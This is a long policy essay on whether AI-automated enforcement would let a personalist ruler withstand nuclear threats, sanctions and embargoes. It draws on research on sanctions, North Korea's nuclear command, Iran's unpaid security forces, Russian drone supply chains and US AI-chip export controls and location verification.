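AI could plausibly fix part of this. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer describe experts who leave, lie or lose heart, and rulers who cannot tell good advice from bad. An AI system with expert knowledge and no career to protect could report a failure on the day it happened. It could also replace scientists the ruler had driven out, just as it replaces generals and engineers in the minimal-staff argument. But the ruler could still overrule it, and a lack of subordinates willing to carry out bad orders was not why Saddam failed.

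Besides expertise, the ruler would need specialised plants and materials, and foreign intelligence services watch for both. AI developers try to stop their models from helping with nuclear weapons, so he might have to rely on a weaker model of his own. AI might help him most by saving time. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country had a weapon. If he finished in half the time, he would halve the period in which an attack could still stop him.

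### Who fires when the ruler is dead?

If only the ruler can order a launch, his enemies have a strong reason to kill him first. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes the ways Kim Jong Un could pass on the authority to fire, each of which has a drawback for him.

A successor with the power to order a launch would be as dangerous to Kim as any other heir. With Kim dead, he might also decide that he would rather live than retaliate. If Kim gives military commanders conditional authority in advance, the weapons are more likely to remain a threat after his death, but a commander with poor information may fire by mistake. Kim has also replaced his senior officers often, which suggests he doesn't trust them much. If he prepares an order in advance and keeps sole control of it, he avoids creating a rival or depending on a general, but an enemy that kills him before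 he sends the order may face no retaliation. 38 North's analysts warn that the fear of being killed first could push him to fire early in a crisis.

The law on nuclear forces that North Korea passed in September 2022 seems to come closest to a strike order prepared in advance. It gives Kim "all decisive powers" over the weapons. If an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a predetermined plan. Under the same law, a command organisation whose members Kim appoints assists him from decision to launch, so "automatically" may not mean that a machine would launch the strike. Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* suggests that the wording may let a designated official authorise the strike.

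Article 89 of North Korea's revised constitution lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the command organisation. Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response* reported this year that the constitution goes further and requires an automatic strike if an enemy kills him, but the wording it quotes is from the 2022 law. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the delegation as new, and suggests Kim may want it partly because launchers that scatter into remote areas could lose contact with him. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article more likely publicises plans that had existed for years. Nobody outside the regime knows what instructions its officers have.

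A ruler who governed through machines could leave them orders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after his death. Human successors might refuse to fire, because doing so would gain them nothing and provoke a counterstrike, but the machines would follow the order regardless.

The Soviet Union came close to such a system in the 1980s with Perimeter, which its leaders could switch on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the high command had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviets considered a version without the officers and rejected it. Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch in haste, since a leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful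 warning.

Soviet officers had reason to value a human in the chain. On 26 September 1983 the early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. A ruler who had automated everything would have no duty officer to question such a warning.

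He would also need a more sensitive trigger than the Soviets did. Perimeter's sensors were built to detect nuclear explosions, and the helicopters that took Maduro from Caracas would not have set them off. To deter such a raid, he would have to tie the system to himself, perhaps through a pulse monitor or a code he entered every day. A false report of his death would then be far more dangerous than it is with drones alone. If the chance of a false trigger were 1 per cent a year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be about 26 per cent. He could make the trigger stricter, but then a quiet killing might not set it off.

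An enemy or a traitor might also deliberately set the system off. The ruler would probably die in the nuclear retaliation along with much of his country, so he has a selfish reason to be careful. But he might not be careful enough, particularly if he had just watched a neighbour's leader die in an air strike.

### A rival with better AI

This protection depends on a few weapons surviving an attack. Mobile launchers have been very hard to find. In 1991 American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's own review found no proof that they had destroyed any. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons are weakening this protection.

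AI that sifted satellite images, radar returns and radio signals quickly enough might track every suspicious lorry in a country at once. If this raised the attacker's chance of destroying each warhead to 99.9 per cent, the chance that any of the 60 would survive would fall to about 6 per cent. The ruler could also use AI to plan movements and place decoys, but the attacker would have better models and more satellites.

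Breaking into the command system could be more damaging, because it would affect every weapon at once. An automated state is more vulnerable to hacking than North Korea. Iranian media reported that Israeli intelligence had followed Iran's leaders through hacked traffic cameras, according to Financial Express, and analysts think this would be much harder in Pyongyang, which has few cameras and a closed network. A ruler who governs by surveillance and drones has filled his country with cameras and data links, which a rival with better AI might use to find him and his launchers. He could put the nuclear force on a separate, old-fashioned system with human crews, but he would then depend again on the sort of people he wanted to do without.

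A rival could also shoot down any missiles that survived. An interceptor in low orbit spends most of its time out of reach of any given launch site. If, for illustration, one in a thousand is within reach at any moment, getting one shot at each of ten missiles launched together takes ten thousand interceptors. Cheap rockets would make that less impractical. In a Forethought podcast in November, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. They also covered possible countermeasures, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

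There are good reasons not to attack. A president would risk losing a city if an AI system had missed a launcher, and nobody could rehearse the attack. Interceptors that protected Los Angeles might do little for Seoul. North Korea practises tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean ports and airbases, as Han describes, and its short-range missiles fly too low and too briefly for satellites to have much chance against them. A ruler of middling power could threaten a neighbour in the same way, although this would deter a distant power only if it cared about the neighbour.

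An AI lead would therefore have to be very large before a sensible government relied on it to disarm a nuclear state. A smaller lead could still do harm, because a ruler who suspected his enemies could soon find his launchers would have reason to build more weapons, scatter them and loosen the conditions for firing. Each of those steps would make an accident more likely, even if no one intended to attack him.

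### What the weapons leave exposed

Nuclear weapons don't stop other countries from refusing to trade. The UN has kept sanctions on North Korea since 2006, and the country's nuclear tests have not led the Security Council to lift them. Relief has come from Russia, which vetoed the renewal of a sanctions-monitoring panel in 2024. North Korea has supplied Russia with troops and conventional weapons for the war in Ukraine and, analysts believe, received food, fuel and military technology in return, according to WTOP News' *Kim Jong Un utiliza la guerra con Irán para justificar la decisión* (2026). Artillery shells did more than nuclear warheads to get Kim this relief, as Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding would suggest. A ruler whose drones needed foreign chips could not force anyone to sell the chips by threatening nuclear war.

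Subversion is just as hard to deter with nuclear weapons. A foreign service that bribes an engineer or plants a virus in a drone factory does far too little damage to make a nuclear threat believable, and the ruler may not know whom to threaten.

A ruler cannot use nuclear weapons against a revolt in his own capital. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite having more than 20,000 warheads. But the weapons could deter foreigners from helping the rebels. Western aircraft struck Gaddafi's columns in March 2011 as they closed in on Benghazi. If he had owned even a few working nuclear missiles, Western governments might well have held back, and the people of Benghazi would have faced his army alone. Some of his soldiers had deserted to the rebels by then, but rebels facing automated forces could not count on desertions.

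## Do sanctions still work when the enforcers do not need to be paid?

Governments use sanctions, meaning restrictions on trade, finance or travel, to change what another state does or to weaken the people who run it. They may freeze one banker's accounts or stop nearly all of a country's trade, as the UN did to Iraq in the 1990s. Sanctions can help bring down a dictator, but someone inside the country still has to remove him, and the people most likely to do that are the ones who protect him.

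### How a shortage of money could topple a dictator

A dictator buys loyalty with salaries, jobs, contracts and chances to steal, a practice political scientists call patronage. Foreign money suits this purpose well because oil buyers, importers and aid donors pay the state directly, and the ruler needs no efficient tax office to collect it.

When sanctions reduce a ruler's income, he has to cut payments to his officers and officials, tax his own people more or rely more on force. If he cuts the payments, his officers and officials have less to lose by changing sides, and a rival can promise them a government that foreigners will trade with again. An officer may attempt a coup, or enough officers may stay in barracks during mass protests.

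Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) argue in *Dealing with tyranny* that sanctions most threaten personalist rulers and monarchs, who depend heavily on aid and trade taxes to fund patronage. Party and military regimes tend to respond by raising more tax at home and shifting spending towards buying off or repressing their opponents.

Escribà-Folch and Wright tested the argument on sanctions and authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997. They used survival models, which estimate a leader's risk of losing office in a given year if he has lasted until then, and corrected for governments not picking their targets at random. Sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose power, through both coups and ordinary handovers, but had little effect on the leaders of party and military regimes. Their 2015 book, *Foreign Pressure and the Politics of Autocratic Survival*, applies the same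 distinction to other tools, including aid, prosecutions and military intervention.

### How strong is the evidence?

Even optimistic estimates of the effect of sanctions are modest. Nikolay Marinov's *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (2005), which covers democracies as well as dictatorships, estimated that sanctions raise a leader's yearly risk of losing office by about 28 per cent. For a ruler with a hypothetical 10 per cent yearly risk, sanctions would raise that risk to 12.8 per cent, and his chance of falling within five years from about 41 per cent to about 50 per cent.

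Amanda Licht thinks such estimates are too high. Leaders who attract sanctions may already be more likely than others to lose power, in which case some of the falls attributed to sanctions would have happened anyway. Her *Hazards or Hassles* (2015) allows for this difference and uses better data on when leaders fell. The estimated effect shrinks considerably, and she concludes that sanctions "rarely destabilize their targets".

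Sanctions may also win a change of policy from a ruler who stays in office. Dursun Peksen's *Autocracies and Economic Sanctions* found that party and military regimes conceded less often than democracies, while personalist regimes conceded about as often. Peksen attributes this to personalist regimes' lack of institutions to absorb the cost. This fits the findings of Escribà-Folch and Wright, although conceding is a different outcome from losing power, and a ruler may concede to avoid losing power.

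Saddam Hussein does not fit the theory well. He was a personalist ruler who survived more than twelve years of some of the broadest sanctions ever imposed, until an invasion removed him. Most Iraqis came to depend on food rations from his government, so the shortage gave him a new source of power over them. An average effect across many rulers can still exist despite exceptions like his.

Sanctions can also hurt the people they are meant to help. In *Authoritarian Responses to Foreign Pressure* (2012), Escribà-Folch found that personalist regimes under sanctions cut spending of every kind and increased repression more than other autocracies did. A ruler who can no longer buy support has to frighten people instead. This is risky when the enforcers are human, because he asks more of his police just as he has less money to pay them.

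Critics often add that sanctions rally people behind their government. Johan Galtung made the classic case in 1967, arguing from white-ruled Rhodesia that outside pressure could unite a society instead of breaking it up. Later evidence is less clear. Timothy Frye's *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019) reports survey experiments in Russia in which reading about sanctions didn't increase support for the government and led some groups to withdraw theirs. Respondents did think worse of the countries that had imposed the sanctions. A rally effect matters less for an automated state, since its ruler can do without popularity.

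### Iran since September 2025

The UN restored its sanctions on Iran in late September 2025, when American measures to stop its oil exports were already in place. Protests over soaring prices began on 28 December and became one of the biggest challenges to the regime since 1979. The UN sanctions were only one cause of the economic trouble. Iran had fought a war with Israel in June, and its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, himself promised to deal with corruption and the exchange rate.

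The US government openly tried to split Iran's enforcers. On 15 January the US Treasury imposed sanctions on five officials, including commanders of the Guards and the police, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Iran's leaders that "there's still time, if you choose to join us", according to Reuters' *US imposes sanctions on Iran over crackdown on protesters* (2026). By then HRANA, a US-based rights group, had verified the deaths of 2,435 protesters and 153 people on the government's side, though later estimates were far higher.

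More sanctions followed on 30 January, against the interior minister, more Guards commanders and two cryptocurrency exchanges registered in Britain. UNN reported in *US sanctions hit IRGC 'financiers' and organizers of shootings in Iran* (2026) that the exchanges had processed over $94 billion in transactions, a significant share of it linked to the Guards. That total counts the same money each time it moves, so it greatly overstates what the Guards owned, but it shows how much business they could still do. The security forces had already crushed the protests, and four months of restored UN sanctions and several years of American ones had not made enough of their members refuse orders.

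Reports of missed pay grew once the war began. Iran International's *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026), published in mid-March, reported that some police special units were being paid late for the third time that year. Some of the men refused to attend pro-government gatherings, which disrupted deployments in several major cities. Iran International is an opposition outlet and relied on unnamed sources.

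By October the problem had apparently reached the Guards. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said Iran was withholding salaries from them and from workers in energy, manufacturing and construction, as Ma (2026) reports in *Iran is running out of money and can't even pay its troops*. Cooper said Iran had been unable to export at least $25 billion worth of oil. Oil normally supplies about a third of the state budget, and inflation was near 90 per cent, so a guard's salary would lose nearly half its purchasing power if it stayed the same for a year.

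Cooper is fighting Iran and has reason to exaggerate, but other evidence points the same way. Hussein (2026), in *Iran’s Financial Woes Hit Iraqi Militia Paychecks*, spoke to fighters and relatives from three Iraqi militias aligned with Tehran and learned that most members had gone at least two months without pay. Ali (2026), in *Iran delays salaries for IRGC under weight of US pressure*, reports that the rial fell from around one million to the dollar to about 2.2 million in the year to September.

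Warships cause much of this damage. A smuggler can get round a sanction by finding a buyer who doesn't care about American law, but getting a tanker through a blockade is harder. In the autumn the Treasury was still pursuing the "oil trustees", the insiders who sell Iranian crude abroad, although it noted in its announcement, *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders*, that no Iranian oil was left at sea outside the blockade.

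Iran's leaders were still in power in early December, after months of missed pay. Men may serve unpaid for a while because they believe in the cause, expect the money later, or fear what the other side would do to them. The Guards also have their own businesses. Iran was never a personalist regime, so its survival doesn't contradict Escribà-Folch and Wright's finding about personalist regimes, but it does suggest that missed pay need not quickly lead to mutiny.

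### Taking away the payroll

In an invented example, a ruler has revenue of $1.5 billion a year and 200,000 enforcers who each earn $5,000 a year, for a total payroll of $1 billion. If sanctions cut his revenue by a third, he has exactly $1 billion left, and any further loss means that some enforcers go unpaid.

Now suppose he replaces the enforcers with machines that cost $150 million a year to run. He can lose 90 per cent of his revenue and still run them. In general, a ruler with revenue R and enforcement costs C can lose a share of his revenue up to 1 − C/R and still pay for enforcement. Automation lowers C, so he can survive a larger loss.

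Automation also changes the source of the danger to the ruler. Human enforcers who go unpaid are armed, know one another, and have families who complain about the price of bread. If the ruler cuts the machines' budget, some stop working, but none join the opposition.

A partly automated ruler could use sanctions as an argument for automating further. If he can no longer afford his 200,000 men, he has good reason to spend his remaining money on machines. Early sanctions, imposed while he still depends on the men, might therefore speed up the automation that makes later sanctions useless. But he would have to dismiss many armed men before he was sure the machines worked, which would be dangerous for him.

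### What the example leaves out

The figure of $150 million assumes very cheap machines. An enforcer who earns $5,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs $2.50 an hour. Replacing all 400 million hours with humanoid robots, at Forethought's figure of $18 an hour, would cost $7.2 billion a year, nearly five times the ruler's revenue. At $1 an hour it would cost $400 million, and he could survive a 73 per cent cut in revenue. Cameras and drones might let him cover the country with far fewer hours. But human enforcers are cheap in a poor country, so its ruler has less to gain from replacing them than the ruler of a rich country does.

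The ruler also has expenses other than coercion. Even if he needs another $300 million a year to keep the electricity and ports running, he runs short of money for human enforcers after losing about 13 per cent of his revenue, but for machines only after losing 70 per cent.

Foreign currency matters more than total revenue. The ruler can pay his soldiers in local money, and can print more if he accepts the inflation, but he needs foreign currency to import parts for the machines. Suppose the $150 million he spends on machines consists of $90 million for foreign components and software, $50 million for 1,000 engineers, and $10 million for energy. Suppose also that $500 million of his $1.5 billion revenue comes from exports and the rest from taxes at home. Sanctions that stop nine-tenths of the exports would leave him $1.05 billion, just enough to cover the human payroll. But only $50 million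 of that would be in foreign currency, $40 million less than he needs for the machines.

In this version the men are easier to keep going than the machines, but the ruler only has to find another $40 million in foreign money. If smugglers charged him double, he could cover the $80 million from domestic taxes. A stock of parts bought before the sanctions would let him hold out longer. A shortage of money would probably not stop him as long as somebody was willing to sell. Embargoes on chips and parts might stop the sales themselves, but they work differently from limiting his money.

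The engineers are the only people the ruler still has to pay to keep the force running, and they could demand much more than their salaries because it depends on them. He can afford to be generous because there are only 1,000 of them. If he had to pay them ten times as much, the bill for his machines would rise from $150 million to $600 million, and he could still cover it after losing 60 per cent of his revenue.

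But foreign governments could afford to be generous too. To win over 200,000 policemen, a foreign government would have to bring down the regime that paid them, whereas it could offer ten engineers a million dollars each and a new life abroad for $10 million. Such an offer is closer to espionage than to sanctions, and sanctions could make it less effective. Blacklisted engineers would have nowhere to go and more reason to stay loyal. A foreign government would do better to keep their names off the list and let them know they would be welcome.

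AI that could maintain itself would close this route as well. It could also help personalist rulers collect tax, which they have long been bad at. The party regimes that Escribà-Folch and Wright study withstand sanctions partly because they can collect more tax at home. A sole ruler usually can't, because he has wrecked or never built the institutions to do it. The minimal-staff argument assumes AI that is good at public administration, which would include finding and taxing income. With such AI, he might be able to raise money as a ruling party does while remaining free of rivals.

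### Isolating the ruler himself

Diplomatic isolation targets the ruler's standing in the world. Other governments can refuse to recognise him, freeze property abroad, ban him from travelling, or charge him with crimes. They often combine these measures with economic sanctions, but some of the measures would lose less of their effect than the sanctions if the ruler automated his enforcement.

Non-recognition has practical effects, because banks and courts need to know who may sign for a country's money. Britain was among more than fifty governments that recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president after January 2019, and Maduro's government could not withdraw nearly $2 billion of its gold from the Bank of England. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves, and no country formally recognised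 the new government until Russia did in July 2025. Maduro stayed in power until American soldiers seized him, and the Taliban still govern Afghanistan.

An automated state needs foreign money to buy what it can't make, so frozen reserves and lost exports both hurt it. A freeze does the most harm when it is a surprise. A ruler who had seen what happened to the reserves of Venezuela and Afghanistan would move his own to a friendlier country before doing anything likely to provoke sanctions.

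Freezing the personal wealth of insiders is supposed to turn them against the ruler. In July the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Ali Ansari, a banker based in Dubai whom it called a key financier of Mojtaba Khamenei, as Shalal (2026) reported in *US issues fresh Iran-related sanctions as conflict flares*. Sanctions can hurt a man like Ansari, and he might decide to cut ties with the ruler. A ruler who relied on automated force would have fewer of these people around him, though he would still need someone to trade and bank for him abroad.

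Travel bans matter to a general with a flat in London and children at school there, but they would mean little to a sole ruler who already lived in hiding for fear of a raid.

Criminal charges have a mixed record. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, but he kept visiting other countries, including members of the court that were obliged to arrest him. His own generals overthrew him in 2019, after four months of protests that began over the price of bread. A ruler with automated forces would have got rid of such generals. American prosecutors charged Maduro in 2020, and he stayed in Caracas for almost six more years.

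An indictment can even lengthen a ruler's stay in power. In *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015), Escribà-Folch and Wright found that when neighbouring countries put human rights abusers on trial, personalist regimes became less likely to democratise, while other dictatorships did not. A junta or a party can often bargain for safety and a share of power after it steps down. A personal ruler has no organisation to protect him after he leaves, and a sole ruler served by machines would have even less protection.

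Criminal charges might work better against the ruler's suppliers. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced the businessman Frans van Anraat to 15 years in prison for selling Saddam Hussein chemicals used to make poison gas. A manager who sold armed drones to a ruler known to use them on crowds could worry about a similar trial. Automated killing would also make the ruler's guilt easier to argue, since he would have no subordinate to blame, although he would probably control the records.

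### What sanctions could still achieve

Automation threatens the goal of splitting the enforcers more directly than any other goal of sanctions. In January, Bessent appealed to people who could have changed sides. A ruler who had no such people would not have to worry that his guards might stop turning up for work when the currency collapsed.

Broad sanctions would then be very hard to justify as a way of removing the ruler. In Iran, inflation hurts the families of the security forces, which gives some people with power a reason to want it to end. In an automated state, the same inflation would hurt people who had no way to pressure the ruler. If machines also did most of the work, he would lose little when those people went hungry.

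Sanctions could still make a ruler less dangerous to his neighbours by leaving him short of money, even if they did nothing to protect his own people. Holding down his own population might cost $150 million, but long-range missiles, a navy or a nuclear programme would cost far more.

Sanctions could also get concessions that don't threaten his rule. A sole ruler might disarm, as Gaddafi did, in return for access to foreign markets or medicine. But Peksen expected personalist rulers to give way because they couldn't bear the cost, and a ruler with cheap enforcers and a working tax system could bear it for much longer. He would be more likely to trade away a weapons programme than to hold an election or release prisoners he feared.

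Denying the ruler inputs is the more promising use of sanctions, and much of the American effort against Iran already has this purpose. In June the Treasury sanctioned 13 people and organisations in a network buying missiles for the Guards. Some of them had reportedly looked for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles (The Jerusalem Post, *US imposes sanctions on networks buying anti-aircraft missiles for Iran*). In July it sanctioned companies and individuals in China, India, Russia and Iran that supported the Guards and the airline Mahan Air (Hilotin, 2026, *US Treasury sanctions networks in China, India, Russia and Iran supporting IRGC*). These measures don't depend on anyone near the ruler losing faith in him, but the sanctioning government has to find each new supplier faster than he can replace the last one.

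## Could cutting off chips, computing power and spare parts disable automated forces?

An embargo, a ban on selling particular goods, stops a ruler from buying what he needs even if he has the money. Human police can manage without imports for a long time. A ruler who replaces them with machines depends on many foreign suppliers, any of which might sell something he needs and cannot replace.

### What the machines consume

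Much of an automated force's intelligence depends on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model for one country's police takes far fewer chips, but they are needed every day. A ruler who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train one.

Very few companies supply these chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC needs lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The fast memory that sits beside the processors comes from two South Korean firms and one American one.

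The small onboard processor that interprets a drone's camera images is much easier to buy. Nvidia's Jetson modules are popular with hobbyists and makers of commercial robots, and Chinese companies sell alternatives.

China dominates the supply of most of the other parts. It makes most of the world's lithium battery cells, and between 90 and 98 per cent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and in the actuators that move a robot's limbs, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Japan's Sony, though, is the leading maker of camera sensors.

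The ruler may also need software updates from whoever built his systems. If he uses a hosted AI model, which runs on its developer's computers and is reached over the internet, he depends on that developer continuously. The strongest hosted models are American.

So the United States and its allies could cut off his best compute, and China could cut off his motors and batteries.

### How long a fleet lasts without supplies

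An embargo stops new deliveries but takes away nothing the ruler already has. Suppose he starts with N0 machines, loses a share a of them each year to wear, accidents and attack, and builds d new ones a year at home. The fleet changes by d − aN a year, so its size after t years is

N(t) = d/a + (N0 − d/a)e^(−at)

The first term, d/a, is the fleet size at which losses equal production. The fleet approaches this size faster when a is larger.

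In an invented example, a ruler under embargo has 100,000 machines, can build 3,000 a year and needs 40,000 to control the country. If he loses 30 per cent of the fleet a year, it shrinks towards 10,000 and falls below 40,000 after about 3.7 years. If he loses 10 per cent a year, it shrinks towards 30,000 and takes about 19 years to fall below 40,000. If he loses less than 7.5 per cent a year, the embargo never disables the force, because 3,000 new machines a year can sustain a fleet of more than 40,000.

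An embargo therefore works faster during fighting, which also raises the number of machines the ruler needs. If he needed 60,000 to put down a revolt while losing 30 per cent a year, he would run short after about two years. The embargo works more slowly when there is little fighting, since machines in depots seldom break. It is slowest against a ruler whose subjects are too frightened to resist, which is also when outsiders have the fewest other ways to help them.

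A ruler who sees an embargo coming can stockpile. Another 100,000 machines at the start would extend his 3.7 years to just over six. He could also reduce his losses by stripping broken machines for parts. Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before the 1979 revolution, then lost access to American spares. It kept some of the jets flying for more than forty years with smuggled parts, home-made parts and parts from grounded aircraft, though most of the fleet wasn't fit to fly at any one time.

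The formula errs in the ruler's favour by assuming that a constant share of the fleet fails each year, when machines bought together tend to age together. Lithium batteries lose capacity even in storage. A fleet with batteries of the same age could appear reliable for several years and then fail within a short time, unless the ruler could make or smuggle replacements. Data-centre chips should last longer than drones because they have few moving parts around them.

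### Russia's drones

Russia is a hard test for embargoes on parts. Since 2022 it has faced export bans from most rich countries while losing drones at an enormous rate. By the formula it should have run short quickly, but it did not, because imports continued. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of the electronics and other goods its army needs were only about 10 per cent lower than before the invasion.

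Russia's V2U attack drone uses many foreign parts. According to Ukraine's defence intelligence service, it can search for and select targets by itself, using a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that the motor, satellite-navigation unit, speed controllers and many other parts are also Chinese, while a sensor is made by Sony and a relay comes from a company based in Ireland. The drone can fly without satellite signals because it navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain.

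The claim that Russia's Molniya drone may use an Nvidia Jetson Orin comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and wants tighter export controls. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that nobody has independently confirmed it. But the parts are ordinary commercial goods, and a firm that sells minicomputers to robot makers has little way of knowing which computers will end up in weapons.

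The embargo did make Russia pay more. Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, found that the prices of export-controlled goods sold from China to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for the same goods sold elsewhere. A ruler could afford such a markup if his machines cost as little to run as those in the payroll example, where he could pay smugglers double and still cover the cost from domestic taxes.

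### American controls on AI chips

The United States began its most ambitious chip embargo, against China, in October 2022. The embargo is meant to slow a rival power's AI progress, and policing is a side issue, but it is the best available evidence on whether governments can keep advanced compute out of a country that wants it.

US policy has not been consistent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition in the Federal Register is that a seller may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to American users. The bureau tightened the controls again with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November,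 as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The new rule deals with companies that rent foreign data centres because they cannot import the chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries, which are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Eritrea. The list would not include an autocracy friendly to the United States. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, because the bureau thinks smugglers are likely to use those countries.

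Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100, a powerful chip of 2022, into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, made the estimate in two ways. It took the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by their likely sales. The two results overlap, but both rely heavily on guesswork. Epoch AI assumes, partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that outsiders detect between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, so its 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

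Two allegations account for most of the known total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

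Trade records also suggest this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Enforcement of chip export controls is limited. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual spending on enforcing export controls.

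The controls have still held China back. By Epoch AI's count, only about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there, against 72 per cent to the United States. But a shortage on that scale matters much less to a ruler who wants to watch his own streets than to a country that wants to train the world's best models. If one H100 could analyse the pictures from 50 cameras (an invented figure), he could watch 100,000 cameras with 2,000 chips. One black-market vendor described a single order of that size to the New York Times in 2024. Smaller purchases are harder to spot. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and institutes buying 56 restricted chips over six months as part of much larger contracts.

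The remote-access rule has the same limitation. Its threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very little for a company training a frontier model, but by the same invented figure it would be enough for 37,500 cameras. An embargo meant to disable a police force would need a much lower limit, which would restrict many more harmless customers.

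### Can a chip report where it is?

Some American lawmakers want to use the chips themselves to help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress, would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are after export.

The leading method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. If a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, a trusted server nearby sends it a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature made from a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres from the server. A reply from Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply, but the speed of light limits how early it can arrive.

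Verifying chips' locations looks cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates that this would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The Semiconductor Industry Association nevertheless called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in private that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but he has nothing from them in writing.

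Better objections concern what the checks would achieve. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that a chip in Singapore may be serving a customer in China. Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its secret key and have another computer answer in its place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its physical peculiarities instead, a method that re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a Georgetown University study published in September, concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings.

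Nvidia has started with a weaker measure. On 30 November it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify the location of chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* (2026) reports that the software does not send the data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips on its own.

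None of these measures would stop a drone. Investigators can use a location check to learn that a chip has gone missing and then pursue the seller, but the ruler's chips keep running. The Act also covers only high-performance chips, not the small processors in drones.

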